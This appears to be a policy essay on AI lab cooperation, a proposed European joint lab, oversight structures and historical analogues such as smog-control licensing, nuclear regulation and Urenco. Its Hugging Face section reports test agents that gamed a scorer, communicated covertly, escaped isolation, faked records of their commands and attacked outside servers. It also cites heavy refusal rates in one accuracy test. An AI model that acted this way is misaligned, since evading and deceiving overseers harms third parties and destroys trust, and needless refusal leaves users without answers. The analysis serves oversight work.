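The model is useful for checking which kinds of cooperation would help, but its percentages aren't forecasts. It has one race and one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can recover from losing a round.

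### What a joint lab would change

If three of the five hostile teams close their labs and form a joint one, three teams are left in the race. With no information about ability, the risk falls from 60% to 33%. If all five join, there is no race.

If the three companies keep their private labs and also set up a joint lab, there are six teams, and the risk rises to 67%. Sharing the gains could offset this, because a company that owns part of the joint lab will mind less if the joint lab wins. Hostility among the six teams would have to fall by more than a sixth for the race to be safer than before.

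EFAI would probably have little effect on how careful AI labs are. Its plans don't require OpenAI or Google to close a lab, and with about a hundredth of their compute, it would barely add to the competition.

Sharing gains can also reduce the risk without a merger. If a contract gave each of the five companies half as much from a rival's success as from its own, the risk would be 20%, lower than if three of them merged and the remaining teams stayed fully hostile. Bostrom's plan for spreading ownership of AI companies could have some of this effect, especially if the companies owned shares in each other.

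Members of a joint lab may also learn too much about each other. Engineers on loan go home with a good idea of how far the other companies have got. If three of the five teams merge but every team then learns the others' abilities, the risk is 53% instead of 33%, so most of the benefit of merging disappears. This problem comes from knowing who is ahead, not from knowing how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, although the test results may reveal how good the model is.

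All of these results depend on the assumption that the winning team loses everything if its AI fails. In the model, a team without rivals would therefore choose to be perfectly safe. A real company bears only part of the harm it causes. If an AI model helped criminals shut down a hospital, the hospital's patients would suffer most. Removing the company's rivals would give it more time for safety work, but it might not use that time.

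### The smog case

In the 1950s, exhaust fumes were causing smog in Los Angeles, but a driver who paid for a cleaner car breathed the same air as everyone else. Customers therefore had little reason to pay extra for pollution controls, and car makers had little reason to offer them.

In 1953 the American car makers agreed to research pollution control together, and in 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' pollution-control patents for free. This looks like a good way to handle safety technology, because companies don't have to reinvent each other's devices and can't keep useful ones to themselves.

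In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that they had conspired for sixteen years to delay pollution controls, according to the history website Pop History Dig. According to Time, the department also accused them of using their licensing agreement to limit what they would pay outside companies for patents, which would have given outsiders less reason to invent.

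The best evidence of delay came from California. State law required exhaust controls on new cars once officials had approved at least two workable devices. The car makers said in 1964 that they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices, all from outside companies, and within months the car makers announced they would fit their own systems to the 1966 models. The Department of Justice argued that they did so only because outsiders had developed similar devices.

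The companies denied wrongdoing. They said they had been cooperating to make progress faster, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. The work was difficult, and the devices cost customers up to $50 each, so the companies might have been slow to install them even without an agreement. According to Pop History Dig, few advances had reached new cars by 1969, but this doesn't show how many would have if the companies had worked separately.

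No trial ever settled the matter. The companies accepted a court order in October 1969 without admitting guilt or paying a fine. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), which revised the order, records that the parties agreed to it without a trial or any finding of fact. Private lawsuits didn't settle it either. By the 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

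Besides banning agreements to delay, the 1969 order prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The government apparently saw the sharing itself as part of the problem. In 1981, however, the Department of Justice agreed not to renew these restrictions. The court withdrew its approval of that agreement because the department hadn't published the required explanation of how the change would affect competition.

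### Why sharing can stop anyone from going first

Suppose a filter costs €20 million to develop. A car maker that owns the patent can expect to earn €35 million from licences once regulators require the filter, so it has a good reason to develop one. Its rivals know this and may try to patent the filter first, because otherwise they will have to pay for licences.

If the car makers have agreed to share patents for free, a company that spends €20 million inventing the filter earns nothing from licences. It also proves to regulators that the filter works, so they are likely to require it sooner, which adds to the cost of every car the company sells. A company that does nothing no longer has to worry about paying a rival for a licence. Each company can therefore wait for another to act, even without a secret agreement.

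A shared research budget would solve part of this problem, because each of four companies would pay only €5 million to develop the filter. But none would gain by installing it before the others. Sharing is most useful when a safety measure is expensive to develop and cheap to use. When the main burden is in using it, as with a long safety check before each release, one company still has to accept that burden before its rivals do.

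AI companies do have some reasons to adopt safety practices before their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Publishing safety methods fits this strategy because other companies can copy them while Anthropic still gets the credit for going first.

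The method depends on visible differences between companies. If all the members of a joint lab adopted each practice on the same day, a recruit couldn't choose one company over another for being more careful. Amodei is describing Anthropic's own strategy, so he has an interest in thinking it works, but the reasoning is the same as in the smog case.

A joint lab could keep some of this pressure by setting minimum standards and leaving each member free to go further. Members could share their safety methods but decide separately when to use them, and each could give regulators its own opinion about what is feasible. Such rules would also reduce the risk of problems under competition law.

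Companies outside the lab would add pressure too. After Congress demanded much cleaner cars in 1970, Detroit's carmakers said the deadline was unrealistic, but Honda developed an engine that met the planned 1975 standard. That made it harder for them to say that nothing could be done, whereas outsiders in the race model make everyone less careful. If an AI lab included every capable company, regulators would have no outside company to check its claims against.

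### What AI rivals already share

The leading AI companies have cooperated on safety without sharing a lab. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has published guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from misuse, and worrying new abilities. If one company finds a way round a model's guardrails, the others can check whether it works on theirs. The information is easy to use and the company that shares it loses very little, so members have few reasons to hold back. Rivals also find it easier to cooperate against an outside threat, and in 2026 some members reportedly began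 using the Forum to detect Chinese companies that were distilling their models.

Most of what the members exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much safer these exchanges have made anyone. The Forum also has no power to inspect a member's lab or delay a release. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, send teams to inspect each other's plants.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but got more of them wrong. Both companies published results that made them look worse than their rival in some respects, which is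 decent evidence that competitors can do useful safety work together. But they tested finished models, so they couldn't learn much about how the other company trained new ones.

That limitation became more serious in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to the Forum for three years. The Forum was not designed to supervise experiments, so it would be unfair to blame it, but sharing information was clearly not enough to prevent these incidents.

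### Agreeing on limits without a joint lab

Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down and let outsiders check that they are doing so. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, including to its training methods. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access and has since begun working with them.

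Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The smog case helps explain why, because an agreement to delay AI models for safety reasons can look a lot like an agreement to delay pollution controls for commercial ones to an outsider. Government approval would reduce the legal risk, but officials would also need a way to tell whether an agreement was made for safety or commercial reasons.

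Government support has so far been mostly informal. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

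OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Companies would agree on a score that no model may go below until researchers reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit.

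On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They argued that shared rules are necessary because without them a cautious company falls behind. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

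The proposal didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or the penalty for breaking it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the statement, concluded that the proposal amounted to having no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, though it did leave out the hard parts.

The race model suggests that safety agreements between rivals are hard to keep. Suppose the five hostile teams agree to a safety level of 80%. Each has a 20% chance of winning and a 16% chance of winning safely. A team that secretly cuts its safety to 60% raises those chances to 30% and 18%, so it gains by cheating. The overall risk of disaster rises from 20% to 26%. If the others suspect this and cut their own precautions in response, the agreement will fail.

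Publishing perplexity scores makes cheating easier to notice, but it also lets companies see who is ahead. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position and decided that shared safety measures were worth the disclosure. In the race model, such information makes teams less careful. But the model assumes that every team acts alone, and companies would struggle to agree on a limit without knowing how close the others are to it.

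Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would have serious drawbacks. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model improves at tasks such as coding by practising them and receiving rewards.

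Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models illustrates the problem. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives the scores from Anthropic's internal measure of general ability.

| Models compared | Result on text prediction | Ability scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost identical | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 was better | 137 and 149 |

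A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make its score look worse without making the model any weaker. And if companies can't improve the first stage, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

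Comparing companies' scores is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 1% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 100. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 10% chance, its perplexity is 10, although it is no better at predicting the word. Measuring the score per character on the same text would fix this particular problem.

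Kaplan also wants companies to track other things, including a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure and leave more room for argument. Independent evaluators are therefore more important, because a company can't settle a dispute about its own model by publishing its own measurements.

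The effect on the leader also depends on whether the limit applies to a model's ability or to its rate of improvement. Under a fixed ceiling on ability, the leader has to wait while others catch up. If every company improves at the same permitted rate, the leader stays in front. A leader therefore gives up more by proposing a fixed ceiling. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

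A fixed ceiling would also help a joint lab that trails the leaders, because it could catch up without matching their spending. The lab could also lend experts to check whether the leading companies were keeping to the agreement, since people who train models know where to look for cheating. But if the lab sold its own models, those experts would be inspecting their competitors.

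## Who could stop the lab if a safety check fails?

A government that regulates a lab it funds and partly owns has a reason to be too lenient, while an inspector from a rival lab has a reason to be too harsh. Suppose a government has put €200 million into a lab and told voters that the lab will end their dependence on American AI. Its regulator then learns that the lab's newest model sometimes breaks out of its test environment. Stopping work for six months would make people safer, but it would also idle expensive computers, annoy the lab's private partners and embarrass the minister who announced the project. If the regulator answers to that minister, it may ask for one more test instead of ordering the pause.

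### The agency that promoted what it regulated

For twenty years, under a 1954 law, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors today, the AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it held back the industry.

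In the 1960s, critics complained that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the location of plants and the environment. The AEC also had a reason to withhold bad news. In the mid-1960s it updated an earlier estimate of the damage from a worst-case reactor accident. The new estimate was much higher because reactors had become bigger, and the AEC didn't release it until 1973.

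The AEC first tried to separate safety from development internally. It put the two groups under different managers in 1961 and in different places in 1963, but both still answered to the same commissioners. Congress then abolished the agency through a law that President Ford signed on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and another agency took over development.

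The split didn't immediately change how the regulators thought. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude. Eighteen months before the accident, operators at a similar reactor in Ohio, Davis-Besse, had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water after a valve stuck open. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew about this, and they made the same mistake.

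An independent regulator can also worry about a company's costs. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks. The NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner money.

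Other critics think the NRC became too strict because people blame a regulator for accidents but rarely thank it for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

The split was still an improvement, because an NRC official who goes easy on a company to save it money is failing at the job, whereas an AEC official could have said that helping the industry was part of it.

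The European Commission is in a similar position to the AEC. It helped launch EFAI, wants more companies to use AI, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The EU already has a better arrangement for privacy, where a separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, checks how the Commission handles personal data. A similar body could regulate any AI lab that the Commission helps run.

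### How nuclear companies inspect each other

The utilities that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after Three Mile Island. They had realised that an accident at one plant could ruin the business for all of them. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost when the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that this made the plants each other's insurers.

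About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. They watch people work, look for bad habits as well as broken equipment, and tell the plant what to improve. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It has traditionally revealed the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers.

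Plants with better INPO ratings have also paid less for insurance. Their insurer, which the utilities own together, covers essentially all of the utilities' nuclear property in the United States, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). INPO membership is voluntary, but Devanney says insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant that isn't a member.

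INPO itself can't shut down a plant. In the 1980s it repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, without much success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its managers, and the top two executives soon left. The NRC could stop the reactors, and INPO knew who was responsible and could shame them in front of their peers.

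American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO probably contributed to this, since well-run plants break down less. But the NRC had also tightened its rules, and many plants had passed to companies that specialised in running reactors. The figure also measures reliability rather than safety, and Davis-Besse was producing electricity while its reactor lid corroded.

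INPO keeps its inspection reports and ratings secret. Its defenders say that plant workers admit mistakes more freely when the public won't read about them. But people who live near a plant can't find out that INPO has given it a 4, and outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient with its members. A consumer group sued in the 1980s for INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. INPO could publish each plant's rating and the problems it hasn't fixed, while keeping its interviews with workers private.

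AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping each other run reactors better, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. AI companies also don't have to share the cost of each other's accidents.

A law could change that. Suppose an accident at any of five labs would cost each of the other four €500 million. Cutting one lab's yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would then save each of the others an average of €5 million a year, so together they could spend up to €20 million a year on inspecting that lab without losing money.

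### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software. Some agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

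These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

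| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing can reach the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board behind the later attack |
| 11 July | Agents begin attacking Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end and the attack winds down |

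The people who saw the June alert could have stopped the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

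Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity on its servers before OpenAI got in touch. METR doesn't know why so many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

A committee would probably have been too slow, because the agents went from setting up their main message board to attacking another company in less than three days. Seven governments might need longer than that to meet. A better safeguard would pause a test automatically when agents get round their isolation, and let it restart only after someone who isn't running the test has agreed.

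False alarms would be fairly cheap. At €2 per GPU hour, EFAI's whole allotment of about 11,400 GPUs costs roughly €550,000 a day, so a false alarm that stopped everything for two days would waste about €1.1 million. Stopping a single test would cost much less.

Investigators may not be able to rely on an AI system's records of its own work. Some agents worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. METR found small-scale fakery of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

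### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI gave three outsiders unusually good access. It let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days, and they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

But OpenAI decided what they could investigate. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation process and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said the report disclosed any other removals important to its conclusions.

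METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its findings. Even an honest investigator will always have this worry if it needs a company's invitation.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should also find out whether particular training runs caused the bad behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents gets. That agency can investigate without an airline's invitation, and the airline can't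 edit its report.

Outside investigators also need employees who feel safe talking to them. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

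Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave few details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have shared real secrets, which any lab would have to take seriously. But the remaining staff now have a reason to say less to evaluators, and the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

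The problem could be worse in a joint lab, where an engineer on loan from a carmaker might have to report a danger in a model that the carmaker is waiting for. Since 1978, American law has protected nuclear workers from retaliation for reporting safety problems. A joint lab's contracts could include similar protection and list what staff may tell outside evaluators without asking a manager.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests

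European regulators are trying to work out whether they have any power over incidents like these. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026 because an Anthropic model had also got into three outside organisations' systems during testing. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

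The companies' best defence may be that the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model into service or on the market. Tests in real-world conditions aren't exempt, but the act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and it isn't clear that an unplanned escape would count as one.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

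On the official's reading, two labs could run the same careless test and only the one whose agents escaped would face enforcement. The threat of a fine might make labs more careful, but the regulator couldn't stop the test beforehand.

The Commission has a stronger argument for models a company sells in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so a careless test could break the rules even if no agent escaped. The argument is weaker for a model the company never releases. According to MLex (2026), some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the EU should update the act to cover models still in testing.

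### Where a non-profit lab would stand

EFAI might instead rely on the act's exemption for scientific research. But being a non-profit isn't enough to qualify, since the act also applies to developers who give their models away.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this exemption is narrow. The act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products but defines neither. Pistillo therefore looks at the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include scaling up a factory process.

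By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while finding a way to use chips more efficiently would be product research. The analogy isn't perfect, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider.

Pistillo also argues that the act can apply to a model the lab never releases, because a lab puts a system into service when it starts using that system for its own work. No court has confirmed this reading, which the table applies to a lab like EFAI.

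| What the lab does | Does the AI Act apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Trains a small model only to study deception | No, because this is scientific research |
| Trains a large model but doesn't use it yet | Probably not yet |
| Uses that model to help build the next one | Probably, if the aim is a more capable model |
| Lets member companies use it in their work | Yes |
| Publishes the weights | Yes |

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their models online alongside a paper may become liable under the AI Act, even if they assume that open research is exempt.

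EFAI's models could easily be big enough to fall under the act's strictest rules. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10 septillion operations, and a tenth of EFAI's yearly compute would supply about 14 septillion.

A fine might not worry EFAI much. The act caps fines at 3% of sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a non-profit with few sales would face at most €15 million. The governments and companies that fund the lab would pay it, and the Commission, one of the lab's founders, would impose it. An order to stop or fix something would be more useful. The Commission has been able to order corrective measures since August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. EFAI could also avoid the argument over exemptions by agreeing in its statutes to follow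 the act's safety rules from the first day of training.

### Four ways to decide when to stop

A lab's founders could let a majority of members, any single member, an independent safety board or an outside regulator decide whether to stop work after a failed safety check. Each rule can fail by letting dangerous work continue or by stopping safe work.

| Who can stop work | How dangerous work could continue | How safe work could stop |
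| --- | --- | --- |
| A majority of members | Most members want the results | Most members sell competing products |
| Any one member | No member knows about the danger, or all of them profit | One member protects its own products |
| An independent safety board | The lab withholds information or ignores the board | The board ignores the cost of delay |
| An outside regulator | The government also owns the lab, or the law exempts research | Officials fear blame for an accident |

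Majority voting fails when outsiders would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a lab has ten members, and releasing a new model would earn each of them €30 million. A failed safety check suggests a 4% chance that criminals will use the model to do €10 billion of damage, nearly all of it to other people. The expected damage is €400 million and the members' total gain is €300 million, but every member still expects to gain from release, so even requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't prevent it.

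A veto is useful if one member is more cautious than the rest or has noticed something they missed. But suppose a safe model would save nine members €20 million each and cost the tenth, which sells competing software, €50 million in sales. Although the members would gain €130 million overall, the tenth would have a strong incentive to find a safety problem. The others may not be able to tell whether its objection is sincere, because almost any powerful model has some real flaw it could cite.

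A temporary veto would limit the damage. Any member could pause the work for 30 days by submitting its evidence to independent reviewers, who would decide whether to extend the pause. Each concern should justify only one pause, because otherwise ten members could take turns and stop the lab for 300 days. Members should also have to declare any competing products, so the reviewers know who might gain from a delay.

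An independent safety board has no product to protect, but the people it oversees may be able to ignore it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board wasn't acting on a failed safety check, and it explained itself badly, but it had the legal authority to fire him. A safety board also needs enough credibility with the staff that they'll accept an unpopular decision.

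A board also needs the power to stop tests, because a model can do harm before its release. In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee authority to delay the release of a model. That authority wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

To be independent, board members would need fixed terms, a budget that the lab can't cut, and direct access to its staff and computers. They should also have to publish their reasons for a long delay, because otherwise they might never face consequences for being too cautious.

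An outside regulator can overrule everyone in the lab, including the board. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), developers might have to make a detailed safety case to get a big training run approved, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. But the plan's international agency would promote research as well as monitor safety, which would recreate some of the conflict of interest at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

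Regulators can also act on poor information, as the US government may have done in the June 2026 shutoff. Inspectors already working inside the lab would be better able to judge an urgent warning, but after a few years they might start to see things the way its managers do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can be stationed at one nuclear plant.

The rules would work better together. The engineers on duty should be able to stop a test immediately, without fear of punishment for a false alarm. The safety board should decide when risky work can restart, and a regulator with no stake in the lab should be able to overrule a decision to continue. Members could still vote on which projects to fund. EFAI's founders should write these powers into its statutes before the first big training run, because members who are waiting for a model will have little reason to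 create a board that could withhold it.

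## Can many firms have access without dangerous models or secrets leaking?

A safety board can order a lab to switch off a dangerous model, but the order won't affect a copy that somebody has already taken. The lab therefore has to decide what each firm may read, use or keep, and an open lab has to do this without favouring any firm.

### What could leak, and who could leak it

Losing the model weights would do the most damage, because anyone who has the file can run the model on rented chips. Training methods are less useful to a thief, who would still need compute and skilled staff, but they are harder to guard because an engineer can remember them without copying anything. A lab also knows about security flaws, such as a prompt that gets round a model's guardrails. It has to tell the people who can fix the flaw, but anyone else who hears about it can exploit it until it is fixed.

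Members' own secrets could also leak. If a carmaker gives the lab engineering data to adapt a model, and the lab then trains the model all members share on that data, a competitor might be able to extract some of it.

Staff can leak secrets deliberately or by accident. Suppliers may have nearly as much access as staff, and EFAI plans to use public computers that other organisations run. Intruders include criminals, foreign intelligence services and now AI agents, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

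A member can also spread a model without breaking any rule. A firm entitled to hold the weights might send them to a subsidiary abroad, or a company the lab would never have admitted might buy the firm. The lab has to prevent this through its contracts, because encryption doesn't.

### More copies, more risk

Suppose each organisation that holds a copy of the weights has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, and that leaks are independent, so a leak at one organisation doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. The chance that *n* organisations all keep their copies safe for a year is then 0.99ⁿ. The table shows the chance that at least one copy leaks.

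| Organisations with a copy | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 91.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

For 50 organisations to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its own chance of a leak to about 0.02% a year.

Real leaks aren't independent. If all 50 firms run the same security software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. If shared flaws account for half of each firm's 1% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 39.5% to about 23%, because many of the leaks would happen together.

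Thieves, however, raise the chance of a leak. A spy who needs only one copy will look for the worst-protected firm, and will try another if the first attempt fails. If one of the 50 firms has a 10% chance of a leak instead of 1%, the chance of at least one leak rises to 45%, even before counting the spy's second attempt.

A bigger project can also pay for better security. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) notes that more participants could make information security harder, while more government involvement could improve it. But the table counts copies of the model rather than members. If 500 firms use a model that stays on the lab's own computers, the lab has one copy to guard.

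### Urenco and A.Q. Khan

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, has faced a similar problem for more than fifty years. It sells enriched uranium to power companies but keeps its enrichment machines secret. These machines, called gas centrifuges, spin uranium gas very fast to separate out uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Centrifuges can produce both the 3–4% uranium-235 needed for reactor fuel and the 80–90% that bomb makers want.

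The three governments signed the treaty behind Urenco in March 1970. According to Bannink's history of the company in the newsletter *Nuclear Monitor*, a partner from each country owned a third of it, and the enrichment plants remained more or less national until 1993. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes a Joint Committee of the three governments that supervises the venture and decides everything by consensus. The governments also agreed on common security rules, but each applied them on its own territory, a minister told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1979).

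In May 1972 a Dutch subcontractor called FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The Joint Committee had to approve anyone from outside the three countries who would see sensitive centrifuge secrets. Albright explains in *Peddling Peril* that FDO avoided this by estimating that Khan would see only less sensitive material. He received clearance for low-level Dutch information but none for British or German information.

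FDO then needed someone to translate its German documents, and Khan spoke both languages. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, records that he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He worked partly in a restricted building at the Almelo plant, where colleagues treated him as fully cleared. He also took documents home, and FDO let his wife translate some of them although she had no clearance.

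By autumn 1975, suppliers were receiving suspicious orders. One, from Pakistan's embassy in Brussels, clearly drew on a specific report by Urenco's Dutch partner. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, but the Dutch economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, decided not to have him arrested straight away. Albright writes that Lubbers saw him mainly as a commercial threat who might pass secrets to American or Japanese competitors. Khan left for Pakistan that December. A British MP later asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard, 1980).

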